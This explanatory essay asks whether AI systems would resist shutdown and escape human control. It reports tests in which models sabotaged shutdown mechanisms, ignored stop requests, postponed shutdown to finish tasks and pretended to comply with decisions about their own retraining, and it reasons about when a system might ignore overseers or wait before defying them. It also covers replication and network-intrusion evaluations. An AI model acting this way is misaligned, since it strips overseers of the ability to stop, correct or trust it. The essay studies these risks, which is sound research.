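- **Act without asking**, which is worth E[*U*], the average value of *U* given what the robot believes.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by telling the person its plan and waiting. A perfect judge allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

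Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other two options. It is better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

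0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting without asking, so the robot has no incentive to defer. If the person errs more often than that, the robot gets a better result for the person by ignoring them.

The break-even rate of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot's own best guess, to go ahead, is wrong. This is because, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot. If the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time.

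A system that judges better than its overseers has no incentive to let them switch it off, even when it is trying to help them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler switch it off, and a superhuman system might see its overseers in much the same way. The incentive also depends on the system's own estimate of how often it is wrong, so an overconfident system would have as little reason to defer as one whose judgment really is better.

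The stakes matter as well as the error rates. Suppose the robot is still 99% sure of a gain of 10, but the unlikely bad outcome is a loss of 500. Acting is worth 4.9 on average, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9*e*, where *e* is how often the person is wrong. The robot should therefore defer unless the person is wrong more than about a third of the time. Even a very capable system would then have good reason to accept a veto on actions that might be catastrophic, provided its objective counts the catastrophe as a loss and it treats the catastrophe as possible.

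Designers could strengthen the incentive by making the system less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In their simulations, usefulness fell more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Even a person who reasons perfectly may not know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. The payoffs are:

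| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant fully shares the user's interests, the pair does better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which is worth 1.75.

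Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Conversely, if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. This is a good argument for systems that explain themselves fully, but it would be hard to apply to a system that observes far more than anyone has time to read.

### Whether these models describe real systems

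The off-switch game assumes that the human's payoff is also the system's own. A system with a separate aim learns nothing about that aim from a person's decision to switch it off. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to such a system and being switched off is worth 0, and it expects people to switch it off half the time if it asks first. Asking is then worth 5 and carrying on without asking is worth 10, however wise the people are. The game therefore describes a system that would have a reason to defer to people, but it doesn't show that current training methods produce one.

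*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why a system might not defer to people: it might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. An example from Soares and colleagues illustrates the second problem. A system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would study the question. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it would have no doubt about the goal itself, which is what its designers got wrong.

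Another objection is that trained models need not maximise expected utility at all. They learn from text and feedback, and their preferences may be inconsistent or incomplete. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, answers part of this with three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, they say that:

- an agent that prefers one state of the button will try to bring that state about;
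- an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference;
- a patient agent will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Patience is what makes an agent useful for long projects, so the last result points to an awkward trade-off.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up, but would rather drop it if its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's requests could prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop. The request also gives the agent evidence that something may be badly wrong.

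Thorstad makes a related point about Krakovna and Kramar's proof that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The proof treats every goal that fits the training rewards as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an albino one as to leave it alone. Modern models carry lessons over to new cases much better than that, though not perfectly.

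These are strong objections to the idea that rationality alone would make a system resist. But Thorstad again focuses mainly on existential catastrophe, where even a slight concern for people should make a system stop. A system that has quietly taken some extra computing power has less reason to think a request to stop is urgent. In controlled tests, some models have resisted shutdown simply to finish a task.

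Developers could also try to train the incentive away. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents in a grid-based game to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that they gave up useful work. When an agent could press a button to extend the game from two moves to five, it chose between the two lengths at random, and it would keep doing so even if the longer game offered far more coins. People might accept that loss in a system that could otherwise take over other machines. Experiments in a coin-collecting game can't show whether the method works on frontier models.

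### From disobedience to severed control

A motive to resist shutdown explains why a system might disobey, but not how it could escape human control. Models already disobey at times, as when they take forbidden shortcuts, but people keep the other three means of control. To escape those, a system would also have to prevent people from retraining its running copies, use programs and accounts that nobody can cancel, and depend only on hardware and networks that nobody can or will cut off. The theory of incentives doesn't show whether a system could do any of this.

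People can also fail to use a stop control that still works. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An AI agent is harder to stop because one company may hold the model, another the accounts it uses and a third the hardware. A stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify who may order a stop or on what evidence.

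Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and they labeled about 80% as having no stop. Incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system, while those involving harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked somebody with clear authority to act. The 80% figure is a poor guide to how often people would fail to stop an agent, since the incidents include so many other kinds of harm. But the two kinds of failure need different remedies, because a better off switch would fix the lack of technical capacity but not the lack of authority.

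With this kind of neglect, people still have control because somebody could shut the system down, but the system has more time to find a way to prevent that.

### Open refusal and pretended obedience

If a system openly refuses an order, people have a reason to use their other means of stopping it, and they can do so without understanding its aims. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 before it knew where the intrusion came from.

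A system that pretends to obey, as Bostrom described, is more dangerous because people see no reason to act. Retraining it is also less reliable because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it has an incentive to make its programmers believe that its goals already match theirs. People could still stop it or cut it off if they realized they needed to.

Waiting is risky for the system too. Suppose open defiance has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year. Waiting is the better choice unless there is more than about an 89% chance that people will retrain or replace the system first. Developers replace their leading models often, so for waiting to make sense, a system would have to expect either to last that long or to pass its aim on to its successor. Pretence is most worrying in a patient system that expects its aim to survive, because an impatient system, or one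 that expects to be replaced soon, would tend to act early, while it is still weak and people can still stop it.

More capable systems may be better at judging which misbehaviour people would catch. Perez warns that a fall in visible incidents could therefore mean the risk has become harder to see. Successful safety training would also reduce visible incidents, so people can't tell from the number of incidents whether a system is obedient or only pretending to be.

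## What worms, botnets and mass outages show about controlling many machines

No AI system is known to have kept control of thousands of devices against their owners' wishes, but much simpler software has. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and several worms have spread faster than people could respond. Some botnets, which are networks of compromised devices under one controller, have lasted for years. As analogies for AI, these cases show how fast software can spread and how slowly people remove it, but a worm is limited to its program and can't devise new responses to defenders.

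### Fast spread and slow repair

The first large outbreak began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental worm. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack* estimates that within hours it had hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then online. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. The worm spread faster than Morris had expected, and he could not call it back. A friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had slowed the network so much that the instructions took more than a day to get through.

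Researchers at Berkeley had a first remedy in less than twelve hours. Livermore cut its connections early, and only six of its computers caught the worm. But sites that had disconnected could not easily receive the remedy. Most machines were back online by 8 November, though leftover copies of the worm kept trying to infect other machines until early December.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy studied a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Microsoft had published a fix more than three weeks earlier. The worm stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to, and it was due to start again on 1 August. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but the machine could be reinfected, sometimes while its owner was still installing the fix.

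The researchers then checked a random 10,000 of these machines every day to see whether their owners had patched them. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. The worm came back on schedule and infected about 275,000 machines within a day. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after that. Many of the machines seem to have been office computers whose users did not know the vulnerable program was running.

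The Slammer worm, in January 2003, spread too fast for people to contain. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of all vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the network but did not limit the infection, because it was already almost complete.

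Slammer was also easy to block, because its traffic was recognisable and few people needed the service it used. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues add that if Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the machines. Defenders who work at human speed therefore can't count on preventing a fast capture of devices and have to rely on recovering them afterwards.

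### Infections that outlast their makers

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long it can take to clean up infected machines. Defenders seized the channel its makers could use to send it commands, and the makers abandoned the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37% a year, halving roughly every year and a half.

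Several governments had run national programmes to help people clean their computers. The Register (2015) quotes the researchers as disappointed to find no evidence that the leading programmes had worked. Differences between countries had more to do with factors like how much unlicensed software people used. About 284,000 of the machines also carried software from a second botnet, which the authorities had already shut down, so some owners had missed at least two infections.

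Nobody was controlling those million Conficker-infected machines, because defenders had seized the command channel years before anyone cleaned the devices. This is encouraging for the AI scenario, since seizing one channel is much quicker than repairing a million computers. This approach works less well when a botnet has no central channel. Mozi, a later botnet, passes commands directly between its devices, and a significant part of it was still active nearly two years after its takedown.

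The Mirai botnet consisted mostly of small internet-connected devices rather than computers. It infected nearly 65,000 of them in its first 20 hours in 2016, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak of 600,000. About 100,000 were enough to disable Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which made many of the world's biggest sites unreachable. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the botnet shrank from its peak at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 devices three months later. By the following summer, security researchers could find only 34,062 internet addresses with signs of infection, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017).

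In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down a botnet called 911 S5 and that police had arrested the man accused of running it. The department linked the botnet to more than 19 million internet addresses, the largest recent figure. The number of devices in it at any one time could have been far lower, because many machines get a new address each time they connect. Moore and colleagues counted two million addresses spreading the Code Red worm in two weeks of August 2001, but at most 143,000 of them were active in any ten minutes.

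### The standard model of spread and removal

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, borrowed a model from the study of disease to explain when an infection of computers lasts. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, restate it. In slightly simpler notation, it is

d*N*/d*t* = *bN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *dN*

Here *N* is the number of infected machines and *K* is the total number of vulnerable machines, infected or not. The rate of spread, *b*, is how many others each infected machine would infect per day if every target were still clean. The rate of removal, *d*, is the share of infected machines that people clean per day. The first term counts new infections, which slow as clean targets run out, and the second counts removals.

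The number of infected machines stops changing when new infections equal removals, which happens at *N* = *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). If *b* is 0.5 per day and people clean 10% of infected machines a day, the infection settles at 80% of all vulnerable machines. If they clean 25% a day, it settles at half. Once *d* reaches *b*, the infection can't sustain itself, so a removal rate of 0.6 per day ends the outbreak. Early in an outbreak, each infected machine infects an average of *b*/*d* others before it is cleaned, and defenders have to keep that number below one.

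Faster spread makes little difference to the final size of the outbreak. Doubling *b* to 1, with *d* still at 0.1, raises the plateau only from 80% to 90%, but it also doubles the removal rate that defenders need to end the outbreak.

Ending an outbreak also takes longer than shrinking it. Suppose a million machines are vulnerable and 800,000 are infected when defenders raise the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.6 per day. Ten days later only about 83,000 are still infected, but clearing the last one takes about four months. If defenders relax before then and the removal rate falls back to 0.1, the number of infected machines climbs towards 800,000 again.

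In *Computer Viruses* (1995), White, Kephart and Chess simulated a network of 100 machines. When the rate of spread was five times the rate of removal, the infection levelled off. When it was 10% below the rate of removal, the infection vanished after reaching a few machines. An earlier IBM paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), found that only a small fraction of known viruses appeared in real incidents, partly because many spread more slowly than they were removed.

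The removal rate can change quickly when people pay attention. In early 1992 news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy the data on hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. People queued around the block for antivirus software. The forecast was badly wrong, and they found few copies of Michelangelo, but they found many other viruses. White and colleagues think this cleanup reduced the world's virus population within days.

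In the model, a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again. In practice, the fix often makes the machine immune to that worm, which lowers *K*. This is probably why Code Red infected fewer machines the second time. An AI system that kept finding new flaws could raise *K* again, and one that hid well could lower *d*. The model therefore can't forecast how a takeover by such a system would end, because all three constants would depend on what the system and the defenders did.

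The simple model also assumes that all machines have about the same number of connections, but real networks have hubs. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that for any network, the threshold below which an infection dies out depends on one number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines connect to which. Suppose one central machine is linked to 100 others that have no other links. The average machine has about two links, so the simple model predicts that an infection dies out if its rate of spread along each link is below about half the removal rate. The largest eigenvalue is 10, the square root of 100, so the rate of spread has to be below a tenth of the removal rate. Hubs make an infection much harder to clear, but they also give defenders a place to start. In this network, protecting the central machine would stop all further spread.

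### One supplier, millions of machines

A software supplier that updates its customers' computers automatically is a very large hub. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and Ortutay notes that their breadth showed how much of the world depends on a few providers. The update came from a single trusted supplier and reached more devices in one morning than Code Red, Slammer and Mirai combined, with no attacker involved and no spread from machine to machine.

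CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half. But many crashed computers kept crashing before they could receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Six days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows software was back online.

If the CrowdStrike repairs went on at a steady pace, the removal rate was about 0.58 a day, roughly 450 times the median rate for Conficker of about 0.0013 a day. The main reason is probably that everyone notices a crashed computer, while one infected with Conficker still did what its owner wanted. A system that took over devices and left them working might therefore be removed at a rate closer to Conficker's, at least until somebody raised the alarm. If it caused obvious damage, it would face repairs at the CrowdStrike pace, although technicians in 2024 didn't have to deal with anything trying to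 stop them.

People in the security industry disagree about what this kind of reach would allow. Sabin (2026), in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks groups of AI agents could have a global impact by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies.

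Both could be right, because they concern different outcomes. The 2024 outage supports Madduluri on how much damage one supplier can cause. It provides little evidence about lasting control, since a crashed computer doesn't follow anyone's commands. To keep control through a supplier, an AI system would have to hold on to the update channel after the supplier's staff and customers noticed, and they could shut the channel down.

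### What an AI system needs that a worm does not

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, so almost any computer could run it. A large AI model with 100 billion weights, each taking up one byte, needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. The small devices in the Mirai botnet had far less. Splitting the model among thousands of them would help little, because the parts would have to exchange data over slow connections for every word the model produced.

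In September 2026, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, responded to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive about a botnet of AI agents. Sabin reports that Lee argued an ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it has captured its devices, whereas AI agents constantly need a model and the hardware to run it. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." If the agents use a commercial model, the company that sells it can watch for misuse and cut them off. If they use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, nobody can cut them off in that way, but somebody has to pay for the computing.

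The first half of the argument has some support, because Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after its safeguards got in their way. But this means that a company's control over its own service doesn't restrain anyone who can make do with an open model. It also wouldn't restrain a system that had stolen its own weights and no longer ran through that service.

The second half holds only if the system can't pay or make somebody else pay. Aguirre told Ortutay that a system running unnoticed on a cloud company's hardware could spread by breaking into more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin. The cost of computing would still limit how fast it could grow. But botnets usually use other people's machines for free, and a system good enough to break into data centres could do the same with expensive ones. The owners couldn't do anything about it until they noticed the missing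 capacity.

A system could also run on a few powerful machines and send commands to the rest, as human botnet operators do. Simple programs on the captured devices could handle routine tasks. If each device needed one new decision a day and the model took ten seconds to make it, one running copy could direct 8,640 devices, and about 116 copies could direct a million. On these illustrative numbers, Lee's leash limits the number of devices much less than it limits the computation available for each one.

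If defenders found and unplugged the powerful machines, the captured devices would stay infected but receive no commands, as happened with Conficker. The system could keep spare copies elsewhere, but each would need suitable hardware, which is much scarcer than routers and cameras. So the number of weak devices a system controls is a poor measure of how hard it would be to stop. Investigators would learn more by finding out how many separate sites could run it and who owns them.

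Small models are slowly weakening this limit. In the cyber contests described earlier, a model that organisations can run on their own hardware matched a frontier model's defensive results, and Anthropic has studied small models in controlled tests, which the next section covers. As small models improve, more ordinary computers can run one that is useful to an attacker. A small model on a captured laptop could keep working for a while after defenders cut off the larger model. For now, though, smaller models are generally less capable. The argument for the device scenario depends on a system that outperforms the best human experts, and a model small enough to run on most captured devices is unlikely to be that capable.

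### What control of a device gives control over

An intruder who fully controls a computer controls only what that computer can affect. Through a captured router, an intruder can spy on or redirect the data that passes through it and attack other machines, as happened with Mirai, but can't move anything in the physical world. A computer at a waterworks may be able to open a valve or start a pump, but it can't make the pump stronger than its motor allows, and if the valve has a handwheel, a worker can still close it by hand. A physical safety limit, such as a mechanical relief valve, works even when an intruder controls every computer in the building, while a limit that exists only in software may fail if the computer enforcing it is compromised.

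Serious harm doesn't require this kind of control. Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but by flooding networks it caused cash machines to fail, airlines to cancel flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle to lose its data-entry terminals. Running a power station takes a long series of correct commands, along with fuel, spare parts and people to fit them, while switching it off might take a single command. An AI system that took over many devices would therefore be much more able to disrupt things than to produce anything, and if it disrupted the electricity grid, it would cut off its own supply.

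## Controlled tests of replication, intrusion and resistance to shutdown

To take over many devices, an AI system would need the ability to do it and the disposition to try. Researchers mostly test these separately. In tests of ability, they tell a model to copy itself or break into a network, often with its safeguards switched off. In tests of disposition, they give it an ordinary job and see what it does when somebody tells it to stop or when a rule prevents it from finishing. A model that does well on the ability tests may never try these things unprompted.

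### Replication in parts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published one of the first broad tests of autonomous replication in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the job into four abilities:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting a copy of the model's weights out of a protected environment.
- **Replicating onto compute:** setting up a working copy on another machine.
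- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run more copies.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test the abilities a model would need to replicate itself, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The tests give stronger evidence of safety than of danger, because a model that lacks any of these abilities probably can't replicate, while one that shows each of them separately might still fail to combine them.

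The best model in the first round had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. But AISI gave each model ten tries and counted one success as enough. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so these scores are a poor measure of reliability.

The models that Black and colleagues tested were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting computing power. They could not pass an identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get model weights past realistic defences. The team concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

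The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue. A refusal counts as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task.

### Replication from start to finish

By 2026 researchers were testing intrusion and replication together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked agents to break into a target machine and leave a working copy of a model there. The largest open model in the test, Qwen3.5-122B, refused in 77 of 124 runs. In nine of the other 47, it produced a copy that responded, a success rate of 19%, or 7% of all runs. The two rates differ only because the model was often unwilling to attempt the task.

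Commercial models did much better. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Casanova-Mazet, who thought the rate of change was what was new in the results. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's. But the experimenters had chosen the weakness in each target, so the agents knew, or could safely assume, that there was a way in, which an attacker on a real network can't count on.

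Writing the program that does the copying is a smaller part of the problem, and many models can now do it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the copy made a further copy that worked. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open models of about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). All 18 of the smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers failed. Writing such a program doesn't require breaking into anything, so the test measured programming skill and not the ability to reach other people's machines.

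### Anthropic's study of small models

A frontier model needs a data centre, which gives people somewhere to look for it and a way to turn it off. In Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, two Anthropic researchers asked whether a much smaller model could replicate itself without one. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

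The reliability figures come from few trials. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four out of five trials. In a separate test of setting up a model on new hardware, success rose from 45% for the first generation of copies to as much as 84% for later ones. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could set up a model on eight of nine types of hardware. An ordinary worm can't work out how to run on unfamiliar devices this way.

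Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. He is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across protected devices. Zhou and Freeman don't claim to have shown this. They call their tests simplified and present the rest as a forecast. The forecast assumes that small models will continue to improve at the same pace, and that a model that matches GLM-5.2 in a simulation would also cope with locked devices.

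Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices taking days to double. In the model of spread and removal, if the number doubles every three days when nobody intervenes, each infected device infects about 0.23 others a day. Repairs at the CrowdStrike rate of about 0.58 a day would be more than enough to end the outbreak, but removal at Conficker's rate of 0.0013 a day would make almost no difference. Removal from cheap household gadgets would likely be closer to Conficker's rate, since infected gadgets would probably keep working.

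The experiments also qualify the point that small devices have too little memory to run a useful model. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on a group of 15 cheap Android TV boxes, although slowly. The model was far less capable than a frontier model, so this is evidence more about a persistent nuisance than about a system that outperforms the best human experts.

### Breaking into a hardened network

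The strongest published evidence on intrusion comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Most earlier test networks contained a planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find a way in that nobody planted.

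In all 12 of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the part of the network that AISI had set as the target, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress had been quick, as no model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

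A typical run was also cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A thousand attempts at the lower price would cost about $168,000. The argument that computing costs keep AI agents on a "leash" is therefore weaker for breaking in than for running large models on captured devices indefinitely.

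Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. One of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent patches. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

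Other conditions could raise or lower the models' results. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, but it had no careless users or forgotten old machines for an intruder to exploit. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

For the device scenario, the test's most important limitation is that it had no defenders. The test supports the premise that an AI system can find weaknesses that skilled designers overlooked, but it does not show whether the system could keep what it had captured, because nobody tried to take it back. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also do not show near-perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

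GPT-6 Astra never failed on AISI's network, but it solved only 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in a set built on real systems, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That was still more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34.

These gains in ability don't necessarily bring worse behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it concerns how the model tends to behave, which requires different tests from those that measure what it can do.

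### Telling a model to stop

In the best-known shutdown experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, models had to finish a set of tasks in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Some interfered with the mechanism to keep working. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the highest rate of interference was 97%, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

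Rewording the instructions changed the results a lot. According to the summary in *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but didn't eliminate it, and where the instruction appeared also mattered. Telling a model that it would never run again raised the rate modestly, and only in models that already resisted. Because small changes in wording can make such a difference, the 97% figure applies to one model in one setup and shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

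The results also don't show that a model wants to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own small experiment, in which a model chose between continuing and stopping. A model may keep going because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks, though the reason initially makes little difference to somebody trying to stop it.

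The largest of the newer tests is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, and tracked what the model did next. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator.

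Most models nearly always stopped when asked to shut down. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Each of the seven models failed to comply at least once. Some carried on after verifying that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix.

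In an earlier set of runs, Biyani and colleagues had given the models no means of checking who had sent the request. They also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read as part of their work, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Ignored a real request it could check | Ignored a real request it could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
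|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 obeyed every shutdown request it could verify and ignored nearly a quarter of those it couldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly everything, including most of the fake requests. So some of what looks like resistance is caution about who is giving the order, and a model without that caution would let any stranger switch it off. The off-switch game leaves this problem out because the robot always knows who is pressing the switch. A reliable way to prove who sent an order would fix part of the problem without changing the model's aims.

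The wording of the request mattered here too. Without the means of checking, models ignored 31.1% of requests that mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, but only 3.1% of those that said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Some models read the budget message as a deadline. Kimi K3, for example, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Models rarely refused openly when they disobeyed. When there was no means of checking, the agent neither stopped nor formally refused in 77% of non-compliant responses, and in most cases it continued the task. An operator who looked only for refusals would miss most of the disobedience.

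The operator could still end the program, so none of this amounts to escape. Even a rate of 0.3% would matter to a company that sends a million such orders, because about 3,000 agents would keep working. But those agents would be fixing bugs rather than taking over machines.

### Decisions about the model itself

Zhang and colleagues tested a more difficult situation in which a simulated person left the agent to carry out a decision about its own future. The agent might have to accept retraining, report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of cases. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

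The definition is broad because it includes arguing openly for an alternative, which many people would want a system to do. But in 70% of the cases Zhang and colleagues counted, the person never got the outcome they needed. In 43% of them, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. This is pretended obedience on a small scale, and a good reason to check an agent's actions as well as its statements.

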